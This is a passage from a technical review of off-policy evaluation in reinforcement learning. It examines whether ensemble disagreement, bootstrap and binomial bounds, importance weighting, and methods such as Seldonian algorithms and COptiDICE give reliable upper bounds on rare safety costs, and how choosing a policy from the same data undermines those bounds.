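*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows how far off an ensemble's spread can be. Where the data don't determine a prediction, the members keep their initial differences. In the paper's linear example, the ensemble variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value, where α is the scale of the initial weights and τ is the scale of the prior. If α is 0.1 and τ is 1, the members' standard deviation is a tenth of what it should be, and if the values are swapped, it is ten times what it should be.

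The coverage also depends on how much error the members share. Even in the exchangeable case, half the variance of each member's error is shared, because every error is measured from the same uncertain truth. The table extends the calculation to other shares, assuming normal errors that average zero across many problems.

| Share of error variance common to all members | Coverage of the highest of 5 | Coverage of the highest of 19 |
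|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 50% (exchangeable) | 83% | 95% |
| 80% | 71% | 81% |
| 95% | 60% | 66% |

Nearly quadrupling an ensemble adds little when its members share most of their error. In user simulation, where models stand in for people, *Wrong Together* (2026) found that 58% of the error variance was common to all the simulators. At that share, coverage would be about 80% with five members and 92% with 19. The shared part could be larger for dynamics models trained on a single set of logs. If those logs lack a hazard, the shared error always makes the cost look too low, so it no longer averages zero.

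### Independent and shared training targets

When training an ensemble of Q-functions, each regression target includes a prediction of later costs. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares two ways of computing that prediction. With independent targets, each Q-function uses its own predictions throughout training, and the evaluator adds a margin for the ensemble's spread at the end. With shared targets, the algorithm combines the members' predictions into one pessimistic prediction at every iteration, which for costs would be the mean plus one standard deviation, and uses it to train every member.

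Shared targets can make the final bound too low, even though they add a margin at every step. Suppose the initial weights create a standard deviation of 1 in the predicted cost at state A and 2 at state B. Suppose too that raising the prediction for B by 1 lowers the fitted prediction for A by 0.8, much as raising one end of a fitted line can lower the other. Shared targets raise B's value by 2 for every member, which lowers the average prediction at A by 1.6. Adding A's own margin of 1 still leaves the upper bound 0.6 below the estimate without pessimism.

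With independent targets, each member's own error at B propagates back to A. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation at A is √(1² + 1.6²) = 1.9, and the bound is 1.9 above the average.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the general result for infinitely wide networks, which behave like linear models during training. Let A be the vector of standard deviations that the initial weights create in a single regression, and let δ be the corresponding random errors. The matrix C describes how the predictions for next states and actions respond to the regression targets. After many iterations, the margins are

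independent: √( E[ ((1 + γC + γ²C² + …) δ)² ] )

shared: (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) A.

The independent margin is the square root of an average square, so it can't be negative, but the shared margin can be because C may have negative entries. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with random data and linear Q-functions, the shared margin was negative for at least one state and action.

Independent targets guarantee only that the bound is no lower than the ensemble's average. The expectation in the formula is over initial weights with the logs held fixed, so the margin leaves out sampling noise and any error in the average. The theorem's infinitely wide networks also model uncertainty poorly. On a small test problem with a gap in the data, ordinary networks with independent targets had a wide spread in states from which the policy would enter the gap and a narrow spread in states beyond it. As networks of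 the theorem's type got wider, their spread became very small and lost this pattern.

The choice of targets had a large effect on learned policies. In the hardest maze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot must combine parts of different logged routes, 64 independent Q-functions scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier results that Ghasemipour and colleagues cite. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks, although their code differed by only two lines. On simpler walking tasks, four members trained on a shared minimum did as well as four independent ones.

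These scores don't test the bounds. The successful versions subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the estimated reward, whereas a 95% bound usually uses 1.645. The researchers chose the larger multipliers for policy performance, so these multipliers don't measure the error in the spread, but they show that one standard deviation had no special meaning.

### Does disagreement rank states by error?

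The evidence for ensembles is strongest on how well their disagreement ranks errors. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) trained policies without any penalty inside learned models of two simulated robots. They selected the policies whose rewards the models overestimated most, then replayed the model-generated states and actions in the real simulator. The table shows how each penalty correlated with the model's squared error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the penalty orders the errors perfectly, while a linear correlation of 1 would also require the penalty to be a linear function of the error.

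| Penalty | HalfCheetah: rank | HalfCheetah: linear | Hopper: rank | Hopper: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (*MOPO*) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation from disagreement and noise | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The penalties ranked states by error fairly well but predicted the size of the error much less well. A linear correlation of 0.52 means a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation in squared error. In HalfCheetah, the rank correlation of the combined standard deviation was 0.82 on logs from other policies and 0.61 on the states the exploiting policies reached. Disagreement is therefore less informative where a policy exploits the model's mistakes.

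Lu and colleagues also found that errors along a simulated episode often spiked suddenly instead of growing steadily. When spikes were defined as the largest 1% of errors, the combined standard deviation was higher at a spike than at an ordinary state 93% of the time. But because spikes are rare, only about a quarter of the states flagged by a high standard deviation were real spikes, averaged over flagging thresholds. For an upper bound on cost, missing a spike is worse than a false alarm, because it can make the bound fail instead of just loosening it.

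More recent results vary with the distance from the training data. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) found that larger disagreement generally meant larger held-out error near expert demonstrations, but that the relationship was weaker and sometimes reversed further away. In Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing task, the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error was 0.56 one step ahead and fell to near zero over an imagined episode. These studies found that disagreement ranks errors least reliably in states the logs rarely contain, which is where the ranking matters most for off-policy evaluation.

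### Does it have the right scale?

Even when disagreement ranks predictions well by their error, the predictions with the least disagreement can still have large errors. In *Wrong Together*, disagreement was good at separating invalid estimates from valid ones, but keeping the 80% of comparisons with the lowest disagreement reduced the share of invalid ones only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

The most detailed recent test of the scale of ensemble disagreement concerns a method for training a four-legged robot from logged data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses a recurrent network with an ensemble of five prediction heads and penalises rewards by the heads' disagreement. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines the released model and retrained versions of it on 200 seconds of robot data.

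Disagreement tracked the ranking of errors closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it understated their size from the first step. If the errors were normally distributed and the ensemble's spread were correct, 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation. For the released model, only 16% did, and the spread had to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68%.

The ensemble's spread understated the error partly because its members shared most of their network. In the released model, each member shared 89% of its parameters with the others, so the heads could disagree only about information that the shared part had kept. On held-out data, the one-step-ahead squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied for retrained models with a shared network, and 2.6 times for five fully separate networks. Both figures come from only four independent stretches of data. Separate networks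 also have more parameters in total, which may explain some of the improvement.

The released model's noise estimate was even less useful, at 1,827 times smaller than the error. The training loss drew a random prediction from each member's normal distribution and squared its error. On average that loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

where μ is the predicted mean, y is the true outcome and σ is the predicted noise. Setting σ to zero always reduces it, so training pushed the noise estimate towards zero whatever the real noise was. Li and colleagues' penalty doesn't use this estimate, but a penalty based on predicted noise would almost disappear with the same loss.

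A larger penalty weight, set separately for each task as Upadhyay does, can correct a spread that is always too small by the same factor. But that factor can change within an episode. In Singh's tests, it rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

### Does it accumulate like the error in total cost?

A penalty method adds a penalty for each step's error separately, so it doesn't require the ensemble's spread to grow during an episode. Running the policy separately in every member and taking the highest total cost does require the spread to grow, because the members must diverge from each other at least as far as they diverge from reality.

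Suppose five models of a car predict sideways drifts between −2 and 2 cm per step, with an average of zero, and the real drift is 5 cm. If each model continues from its own predictions, their predicted positions span 4 metres after 100 steps. If the software instead resets them all to their average position before each step, the final positions span only 4 cm. In both cases, the average position is off by 5 metres and every model is off by at least 3 metres.

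Li and colleagues' released code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member. Singh found that only 4.6% of errors at 100 steps were within one standard deviation. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised this to 33%. Three fully separate networks reached 48% on held-out episodes, well short of the 68% expected for normally distributed errors.

In *HopCast*, Shahid and Fleming (2025) found the same sensitivity to how the evaluator combines predictions, using ensembles trained on five simulated physical and biological systems. They measured coverage at nine levels from 10% to 90%. Merging the members into a single normal distribution at every step gave a typical gap of about 27 percentage points between stated and actual coverage. Passing forward only the mean prediction gave about 15 points, and following separate random trajectories gave about 9. Adding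 members widened the intervals only up to a limit, so a larger ensemble couldn't correct intervals that were still too narrow at that limit.

Separate trajectories can also converge on the wrong answer. Khan and Šiljak describe a result by Berger and colleagues for models that simulate episodes in a learned internal space. The simulated episodes drifted towards regions with plenty of training data, where the ensemble members agreed, and away from what would really have happened. The models overestimated rewards when those regions were associated with high reward. For a safety cost, the equivalent error would be a simulated episode that returns to familiar, safe states after an action that really leads to an accident.

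All these tests measure errors in predicted states. The error in a policy's total cost could be smaller, because some state errors cancel or don't affect cost, or larger, if a small state error makes the model miss a fall. Singh couldn't compare the penalty with the error in total reward because the released data omit the speed commands that the reward depends on. Kostrikov and Nachum's naive ensembles, by contrast, gave poor intervals for total reward.

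### Why ensembles remain popular

Ensembles take much less compute than a bootstrap that refits a network hundreds of times. They work with almost any network and need neither the logging policy's action probabilities nor a learned density ratio. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, training four separate Q-functions ran at 64% of the speed of training one, and training 64 ran at 11%. Sharing most of the network among the 64 members raised the speed to 88%, but these shared ensembles failed for most settings on the maze tasks.

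Lu and colleagues tuned the type of penalty, its weight, the number of models and the length of simulated episodes for each of 12 robot datasets. The policies' average score rose from 34.2 with *MOPO*'s usual settings to 65.2. A single configuration for all the datasets, which used the combined standard deviation as the penalty and adjusted its weight automatically, scored 49.0.

Good rankings help explain these gains. During policy training, a penalty only has to make unreliable states less attractive than reliable ones, and tuning can correct its size. The best weights for the combined standard deviation ranged from 0.99 to 37.28 across Lu and colleagues' datasets. An evaluator who can't run the target policy has no scores for choosing a weight.

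Ensembles can also help compare policies, since an error that affects two policies equally cancels when the evaluator subtracts one cost from the other. *Wrong Together* found that disagreement identified invalid estimates more accurately for differences between groups than for the groups' own values. But an error that cancels in a comparison still matters when the evaluator checks a policy against a fixed budget. If every member underestimates two policies' costs by 4, the ensemble ranks them correctly, but it estimates a cost of 24 for a policy that truly costs 28 and so wrongly places it within a budget of 25.

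## Do results measured on rewards carry over to rare safety costs?

Most of the coverage results described so far come from tasks where rewards are common, and most count a miss on either side of an interval. Examples include *CoinDICE* by Dai and colleagues and *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The second paper reports the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals on rewards over 200 trials, and finds the intervals too optimistic with fewer than about 200 logged episodes. In Mountain Car, every step costs 1, so even a short log contains hundreds of observed costs. A safety cost, however, may be zero in nearly every episode, and a certificate fails only when the upper bound is too low.

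### Fifty episodes without a violation

Suppose a policy violates a safety rule in 2% of episodes and each violation has a cost of 1, so the policy cost is 0.02. The evaluator has 50 episodes logged under the target policy itself. This is the easiest case for evaluation because it involves no importance weights, model or missing actions.

The chance that none of the 50 episodes contains a violation is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. In that case the estimate and its standard error are zero, so the normal upper bound is zero. Every bootstrap resample is also free of violations, so the bootstrap bound is zero too. Both 95% bounds therefore fall below the true cost at least 36% of the time.

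An exact binomial bound instead asks how high the violation rate could be before a clean log became implausible. For n clean episodes, the 95% bound is

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 5.8% for n = 50. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their actual coverage never falls below the stated level. The price is a wider interval. With a budget of one violation per 100 episodes, the exact bound can't certify any policy from 50 episodes, and certification takes 299 clean ones. The normal bound would certify the 2% policy 36% of the time.

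Real failure rates can be much lower. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) puts the baseline failure rate of a four-legged robot at about 3.6 in 10,000. At that rate, 98% of 50-episode logs contain no failure. The paper samples failure-prone scenarios more often and gives them lower weights, but this requires running the policy.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that for any fixed sample size, the coverage of the normal interval approaches zero as the true rate approaches zero. Many of these failures are harmless for certification. If the true rate is 0.1% and the budget is 1%, an upper bound of zero is wrong, but the policy is still within budget. The dangerous policies are those that exceed the budget but whose violations are rare enough to be missing from the log.

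### Good coverage with the misses on one side

More data reduces the problem but also makes it harder to detect. The table shows what the evaluator would compute from 200 episodes of the same policy.

| Violations logged | Estimate | Standard error | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | below 0 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.9% |

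The upper bound fails if the log contains at most one violation, which happens 8.9% of the time. The lower bound fails if the log contains nine or more, which happens 2.0% of the time. Together the bounds form a two-sided 90% interval with 89% coverage. A researcher who measured only the interval's coverage would conclude that the method worked, although the upper bound fails almost twice as often as it should.

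Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, explain that a good two-sided method may make a poor one-sided bound because errors at the two ends can offset each other. In the extreme case, the true cost is above the interval in every miss, so the upper end of a 95% interval fails 5% of the time instead of 2.5%.

A calculation by Brown and colleagues comes close to this extreme. For a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval climbs to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592. At 591, the interval misses the true rate in 5.5% of logs. Logs with no violations make up 5.2 of those 5.5 percentage points, and their upper end is always too low. With one more observation, the upper end for logs with a single violation falls from 0.5006% to 0.4997%, just below the true rate, so these logs, another 15% of the total,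 now miss as well.

An evaluator could replace the normal bound with the exact one whenever a log contains no violations. At 592 observations, this would fix the bound for those logs but not for logs with one violation. Many textbook rules allow the normal interval once the expected number of events reaches 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can then still be as low as 87.5% or 92.6%, respectively, however large the sample.

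### Why low estimates have small margins

As with bootstrapped fitted Q-evaluation, when the cost estimate from a log is too low, the margin is also small, because the standard error is computed from the same few observed violations. In the table, the margin is 0.8 points for an estimate that is 1.5 points too low and 2.4 points for one that is 2.5 points too high.

This happens whenever costs are skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. A standard large-sample expansion gives the approximate failure rate of a "95%" normal upper bound as

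5% + 11% × skewness / √n.

For a lower bound, the second term is subtracted, so it cancels in a two-sided interval. For a rare violation with probability p, the skewness is roughly 1/√p, and the excess becomes 11%/√(np). The excess therefore depends on the expected number of violations, np. Getting the failure rate down to about 6% takes roughly 120 expected violations, which means 6,000 episodes for the policy with a 2% violation rate and over 300,000 for the robot.

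Thomas and colleagues measured the effect for lower bounds, the kind used for rewards. They drew samples from a skewed distribution chosen to resemble importance-weighted returns and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean, with 100,000 trials for each sample size. The Student's t bound failed less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its failure rate approached 5% as the samples grew. An upper bound on the same mean would instead fail more than 5% of the time; the formula gives a failure rate of about 8.5% with 20 observations.

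*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* observes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so evaluators use normal approximations instead. Testing these approximations on rewards can make them look safer than they are for costs.

### Importance weights shrink the sample

A log collected by a different policy may contain much less information about the target policy than its length suggests. Suppose the logging policy takes a risky route in 10% of episodes and the target policy takes it in 80%. One in five risky episodes ends in a violation, and no other episodes do. The target policy's violation rate is 16%, but the logged rate is only 2%, so 50 logged episodes are again free of violations 36% of the time. In that case the normal and bootstrap bounds are again zero, although the true cost is now eight times as high. Even the 5.8% bound is too low,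 because it is calculated as if the target policy had collected all 50 episodes.

A common correction replaces the number of episodes with an effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is an episode's importance weight. In this example a risky trip has a weight of 8 and any other trip has a weight of 0.22. A log with five risky trips has an effective size of about 8. An exact bound for eight clean episodes is 31%, which is above the true rate.

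This correction is approximate, and it fails when the log contains no risky trips. All the weights are then equal, so the effective size is 50 even though the log contains no information about the risky route.

For weighted surveys, Liu and Kott instead compute the effective sample size from the estimated variance of the proportion. That variance is zero when nobody in the sample has the trait, so they follow an existing convention and use the full sample size. This may be reasonable when survey weights vary little, but in the risky-route example it would bring back the 5.8% bound that fails.

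### When a safe bias becomes unsafe

Clicks were a rare reward in the advertising simulator that Thomas and colleagues used. Users clicked in only about 0.38% of transitions when the policy chose between two types of advertisement at random. If a log contained no clicks, a lower bound of zero on the number of clicks would be correct but useless. If the rare event were an accident instead, a log with no accidents would give an upper bound of zero, which would be wrong.

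Importance weighting has a similar asymmetry. Hanna and colleagues note that most importance weights are close to zero, which pulls the estimate towards zero. A few datasets with huge weights keep the estimate right on average, but a typical dataset gives a value that is too low. Underestimating is safe for a lower bound on a non-negative reward but unsafe for an upper bound on cost.

They ran into this problem in their own experiments, because both test tasks had negative rewards, which are effectively costs. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping the raw weighted returns gave overconfident bounds. They therefore rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, which amounts to the opening section's remedy of estimating "maximum cost minus cost".

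Weighting costs directly and weighting converted rewards can give very different estimates. In the earlier one-step task, the target policy half the time takes a risky action that costs 40 and otherwise takes a cautious action that costs 0, so its policy cost is 20. Suppose the largest possible cost is 100 and the logging policy now takes the risky action only 1% of the time, so 61% of 50-episode logs don't contain it. From such a log, weighting the costs directly gives an estimate of 0. Each cautious episode has a weight of 0.505 and a converted reward of 100, so weighting the rewards gives 50.5, which corresponds to a cost of 49.5.

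The conversion doesn't help every estimator. If the weights are normalised to sum to 1, the weighted average of 100 − c is 100 minus the weighted average of c, so the cost estimate is 0 either way. The doubly robust estimate doesn't change either, provided the evaluator converts the Q-function's predictions along with the costs. These estimators need another protection against the missing action.

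Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call the conversion a "mirroring trick" and use it to get upper bounds for one-step problems. Their proof needs a known lower limit on the weighted values but no upper limit. Weighted rewards can't be negative, so a lower bound on "1 minus reward" is easier to prove than an upper bound on reward, and subtracting that lower bound from 1 gives the upper bound. They can also add a reward predictor to reduce the variance, truncating its predictions to preserve the lower limit. The bounds hold at every sample size, even when the evaluator uses the data collected so far to decide when to stop.

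The concentration inequality that Thomas and colleagues designed also gives only a lower bound on the mean. It caps very large weighted returns, which is valid because capping can only lower the mean. Capping weighted costs in the same way would lower an upper bound on cost, so the evaluator has to convert the costs first.

The default value also matters for other measures of risk. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that a default of 0 in an importance-weighted risk estimate amounts to a preference for risk.

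### Correcting for skew

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap takes its bound from the sorted bootstrap estimates, but shifts the cut-off according to the skew of the data and the share of bootstrap estimates that fall below the original estimate. In Thomas and colleagues' test on the skewed distribution, the BCa lower bound had an error rate of around 5% at every sample size from 20 to 2,000.

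That distribution was continuous, whereas rare violations produce many tied estimates. In the log with one violation in 200 episodes, where the true rate is 2%, the ordinary percentile bound is 1.5%. About 37% of resamples also contain exactly one violation, so their estimates equal the original. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm counts only the estimates strictly below the original, which gives a BCa bound of about 1.0%, further below the true rate than the uncorrected bound. Counting half of the ties as below raises the BCa bound to about 2.0%, compared with an exact bound of 2.4%.

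A studentised bootstrap accounts for the link between low estimates and small margins. It divides the error in each resample by that resample's own standard error, then uses the distribution of these ratios in place of the normal multiplier. Resamples with few violations have small standard errors and therefore large ratios, which widens the upper margin. But a resample with no violations has a standard error of zero, so its ratio isn't finite. With one logged violation, 37% of resamples have no violations, and the bound has no finite value. With three, just under 5% have none, and the bound is about 3.2%, compared with 2.9% for the normal bound.

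Neither bootstrap can give an upper bound above zero when the log has no violations, because every resample also has none. Some formulas for proportions can, including Kott and Liu's, which shifts the estimate up by about one violation and widens the margin. It gives a bound of 4.3% for 50 episodes without a violation. In Liu and Kott's comparison of one-sided bounds from 30 observations, this method and a related one by Cai had coverage close to 95% at almost every event rate. For rare events, their coverage dipped to 90.1% and 88% at the worst rates. These formulas apply to yes-or-no outcomes from simple or stratified samples. Costs that vary in size, or episodes with very uneven weights, need a different method.

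### Few tests use real cost signals

Few published off-policy tests seem to measure how often an upper bound on a rare safety cost is too low. Hanna and colleagues reported one-sided error rates in Mountain Car and CliffWorld, but every step in those tasks carried a penalty, so the penalties were not rare.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the closest tests. An agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid and lost a point on a separate safety signal for every action it took in a pit. One of the paper's methods returned a new policy only if it passed a test on both the main reward and the safety signal. The test used doubly robust estimates with Student's t bounds and allowed a total error rate of 10%, split equally between the two signals, so each bound was one-sided at 95%. Across 1,200 runs for each dataset size, from 10 to 2,000 episodes, the share of returned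 policies that did worse than the logging policy on either signal stayed below 10%.

This result is encouraging, but pits filled about 30% of the cells, so violations were far from rare. The failure rate also describes the returned policies rather than the bounds. When the evidence is weak, the method stays close to the logging policy, which counts as a success. If it did so in 80% of runs, an overall failure rate of 8% would mean that 40% of the remaining policies had failed. Satija and colleagues also applied the method to hospital records of sepsis treatment, where nobody knows the true values.

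Research on safe policy learning uses real cost signals more often but rarely measures coverage. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares estimated and true costs during training and finds that a standard method underestimates them. It adds a margin for uncertainty and verifies the resulting upper bound with a plot, but doesn't report how often the bound fails. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also warns that off-policy data can lead to underestimated costs. To counter this, it estimates cost as the average of several cost critics plus k standard deviations, where k is a tuning parameter.

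Haroon and Fleming use an exact test on a safety benchmark, labelling each episode by whether its total cost exceeded the budget. Such labels avoid the normal approximation, but they can't show that the average cost is within budget, since every episode labelled safe might have cost nearly the full budget. Labelling each episode by whether it had any cost at all would be more useful for bounding the average. If none of the 50 episodes logged under the target policy had any cost, and no episode could cost more than 200, the upper bound on the policy cost would be 5.8% of 200, or 11.6, which is below a budget of 25.

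## Does the bound survive being used to choose the policy?

A 95% upper bound holds for 95% of datasets if the evaluator fixes the target policy before seeing the data. Nearly all the theorems in the earlier sections assume this. In practice, the evaluator often uses the same logs to choose the policy, by comparing candidates or running an optimiser that favours low estimated cost. The search then tends to pick a policy whose cost the logs happen to underestimate, which is also when its bound is most likely to fail.

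### Twenty unsafe candidates

Suppose 20 candidate policies all cost just over the budget, and the evaluator computes a 95% bound for each from a separate log. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Every bound has its stated coverage, but an evaluator who deploys whichever candidate passes will deploy an over-budget policy almost two times in three.

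If all 20 bounds come from the same log, their errors are partly shared and the risk is lower. With normal errors and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the risk is 34%. Whatever the correlation, the risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks (Boole's inequality).

Under that rule, the evaluator can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing each of the 20 bounds a failure rate of 0.25%, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.81. With a standard error of 2 and a budget of 25, a candidate then needs an estimate of 19.4 or less to pass, compared with 21.7 for a single test.

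The correction also relies more heavily on the normal approximation. With 120 expected violations, the "95%" bound in the previous section failed about 6% of the time. By the same expansion, a "99.75%" bound would fail about 0.45% of the time, nearly twice the permitted 0.25%.

### What an optimiser does to the estimate

An optimiser compares far more than 20 policies. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with ten possible actions at each, and the true cost of every action is 1. Every policy then costs 20, which is over a budget of 15. The logged cost of each action at each step has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.3. For a policy fixed in advance, the standard error is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, and the chance that its upper bound falls within the budget is less than one in ten million.

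When an optimiser picks the action with the lowest estimate at every step, the chosen actions appear to cost 0.54 each, because the lowest of ten normal errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero. The policy's estimated cost is then 10.8, with a "95%" upper bound of 13.0, so it passes almost every time.

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in randomly generated problems. One baseline fitted a model to the logs and found the best policy that met the cost limit in that model. With little data, its policies severely exceeded the limit in the real environment. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser exploiting states and actions that the logs contained little information about.

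### Bounds for every policy at once

If a bound holds simultaneously for every policy in a class, it still holds for whichever policy the evaluator picks from that class. The example above has 10²⁰ policies, so Boole's inequality requires a multiplier of 9.6. This raises the chosen policy's bound to 23.6, which is correctly above 20. But this works only because the errors in the example are exactly normal. No real log justifies a normal approximation for probabilities as small as 5 in 10²².

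Concentration inequalities avoid that approximation but need a much larger margin. For a policy network with 10,000 32-bit weights, if every setting of the weights counts as a separate policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.3 times the largest possible episode cost, even if the evaluator could observe 10,000 episodes of each policy. Reducing the margin to 2.5% of the largest cost would take about 177 million episodes per policy. A complexity measure that groups similar policies together could reduce these figures.

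Some of the uncertainty penalties described earlier also give bounds that remain valid when used to choose the policy. A limit on a model's total-variation error at every state and action doesn't depend on the policy, so the resulting bound holds for all policies at once, which partly makes up for its very large margin. The count-based penalty doesn't give such a bound, because its proof treats the target policy's true future cost as a function chosen independently of the logs.

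### Setting data aside for one test

A held-out test avoids the need to bound every policy. Thomas and colleagues use one in their policy improvement algorithm, which can be adapted to a cost budget as follows.

1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy using only the training set.
3. Compute the candidate's upper bound from the test set.
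4. Return the candidate if the bound is within budget. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The candidate doesn't depend on the test set, so for the test it counts as a policy fixed in advance. The search can consider any number of policies without affecting the bound's coverage.

The main drawback of splitting the data is that the test and the search each have fewer episodes. Testing on four-fifths of the episodes makes the standard error 12% larger, and the search has only the remaining fifth to learn from. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict the bound each policy would get on the test set, and they favor policies that are predicted to pass. With few episodes, this search still overfits and proposes policies that fail the test. Cross-validation reduces the problem by limiting how far the candidate can move from the initial policy. In Mountain Car, the version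 based on a concentration inequality needed 900 episodes to improve on the initial policy without cross-validation and 400 with it.

Testing a second candidate on the same test set after the first fails weakens the guarantee. If each test has a permitted failure rate, δ, of 5%, the risk of approving a bad policy can reach 10% over the two tests. Thomas and colleagues' original paper gave a limit of 2δ for any number of repeated rounds, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to kδ for k rounds. With 20 rounds at 5%, that limit is 100%. A lower limit of 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which would be 64% here, remained unproved because the rounds share training data.

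The repeated version that Thomas and colleagues recommend also keeps old test data after each change of policy. Those data influence which policy collects the next episodes, and so which candidate the search proposes next. They accept this small dependence to get a larger test set. In their experiments, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car and never in the other two tasks, although the permitted rate was 5%. But these were lower bounds on rewards, and skewed importance weights make such bounds less likely to fail than upper bounds on costs.

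A held-out test removes the selection effect caused by sampling noise, but it may not remove the one caused by bias. Suppose 20 policies all cost 26, and a misspecified Q-function estimates each with a fixed error whose standard deviation across policies is 2. The policy with the lowest estimate will appear to cost about 22.3. If the test fits the same kind of Q-function to new episodes from the same logging policy, it will reproduce that error, and with enough data the policy will appear to meet a budget of 25. Importance weighting avoids this bias if the logged data cover the policy's actions well, but its variance grows as the search moves away from the logging policy.

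### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended this approach from reinforcement learning to machine learning in general. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, if it satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. For a cost budget, g would be the policy cost minus the budget. The probability covers the whole procedure, including the search, so selecting a solution can't invalidate the guarantee. An algorithm that relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as exact normality, is called quasi-Seldonian.

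In a test on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, a policy calculated the insulin dose before each meal, and a new policy was not allowed to increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. An ordinary algorithm, which returned the policy with the best importance-weighted estimate, often broke this constraint even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it found improved policies with between one and five months of data.

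There were no failures in 200 trials, so the failure rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. As in the tests by Satija and colleagues, keeping the initial policy counts as a success, so this rate doesn't measure how often the bound fails.

### How COptiDICE computes its upper bound

Another approach, COptiDICE, puts the upper bound inside the optimisation. This distribution-correction method repeats three updates to learn a high-reward policy from logged data while trying to keep the policy's cost within a limit.

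1. Treat r − λc as the reward, where λ is the current price of a unit of cost, and find density ratios that favour transitions with better outcomes than expected.
2. Compute an upper bound on the cost implied by those ratios.
3. Raise λ if the bound exceeds the budget, and lower it otherwise.

With the penalty that Lee and colleagues used in their small problems, the first update gives

w(s, a) = max( 0, 1 + e(s, a)/α ), where e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s).

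The function ν estimates future value, so e measures how much better a transition was than expected. A larger α keeps the ratios closer to 1 and the policy closer to the logged behavior. To get a policy that can choose actions, the method trains a network to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by w.

A simpler version of the method compares the budget with the plain cost estimate, the average of w × c over the logs. Lee and colleagues argue that relying on a plain estimate is riskier for costs than for rewards. The constraint depends on the absolute cost, whereas errors in estimated rewards may do little harm if the actions are still ranked correctly.

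The full version reweights the logged transitions much as CoinDICE does, within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ε from equal weights. The resulting upper bound is

U = min over τ ≥ 0 and χ of τ · log( mean of exp(ℓ/τ) ) + τε,

where ℓ = w · [ c + γχ(s′) − χ(s) ] + (1 − γ)χ(s₀). The function χ enforces the flow identity, and τ controls how strongly the reweighting favours transitions that raise the cost. U is a cost per step, on the same scale as the budget.

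CoinDICE recalculates the density ratios for every reweighting. COptiDICE keeps the ratios from its first update, which avoids a nested optimisation. But CoinDICE's coverage theorem applies to the nested problem, and Lee and colleagues don't prove a corresponding result for COptiDICE's version.

Their choice of ε doesn't correspond to a definite confidence level either. In the small problems they set it to 0.1/N, where N is the number of episodes. The margin would be 0.45 standard errors (67% coverage) if the steps within an episode were perfectly correlated, and 3.2 standard errors (99.9% coverage) if the steps were independent and every episode lasted the full 50 steps. Both coverage figures assume normal errors, no bias and a policy fixed in advance.

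For large problems, the method estimates U from batches of 1,024 transitions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a bias. For fixed τ and χ, the bound is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. They report that the approximation still worked well in practice.

### Constraint violations with and without the bound

Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 random problems with 50 states and four actions, and set a cost limit of 0.1 per step. The logging policy had a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11, and the logs contained between 10 and 2,000 episodes.

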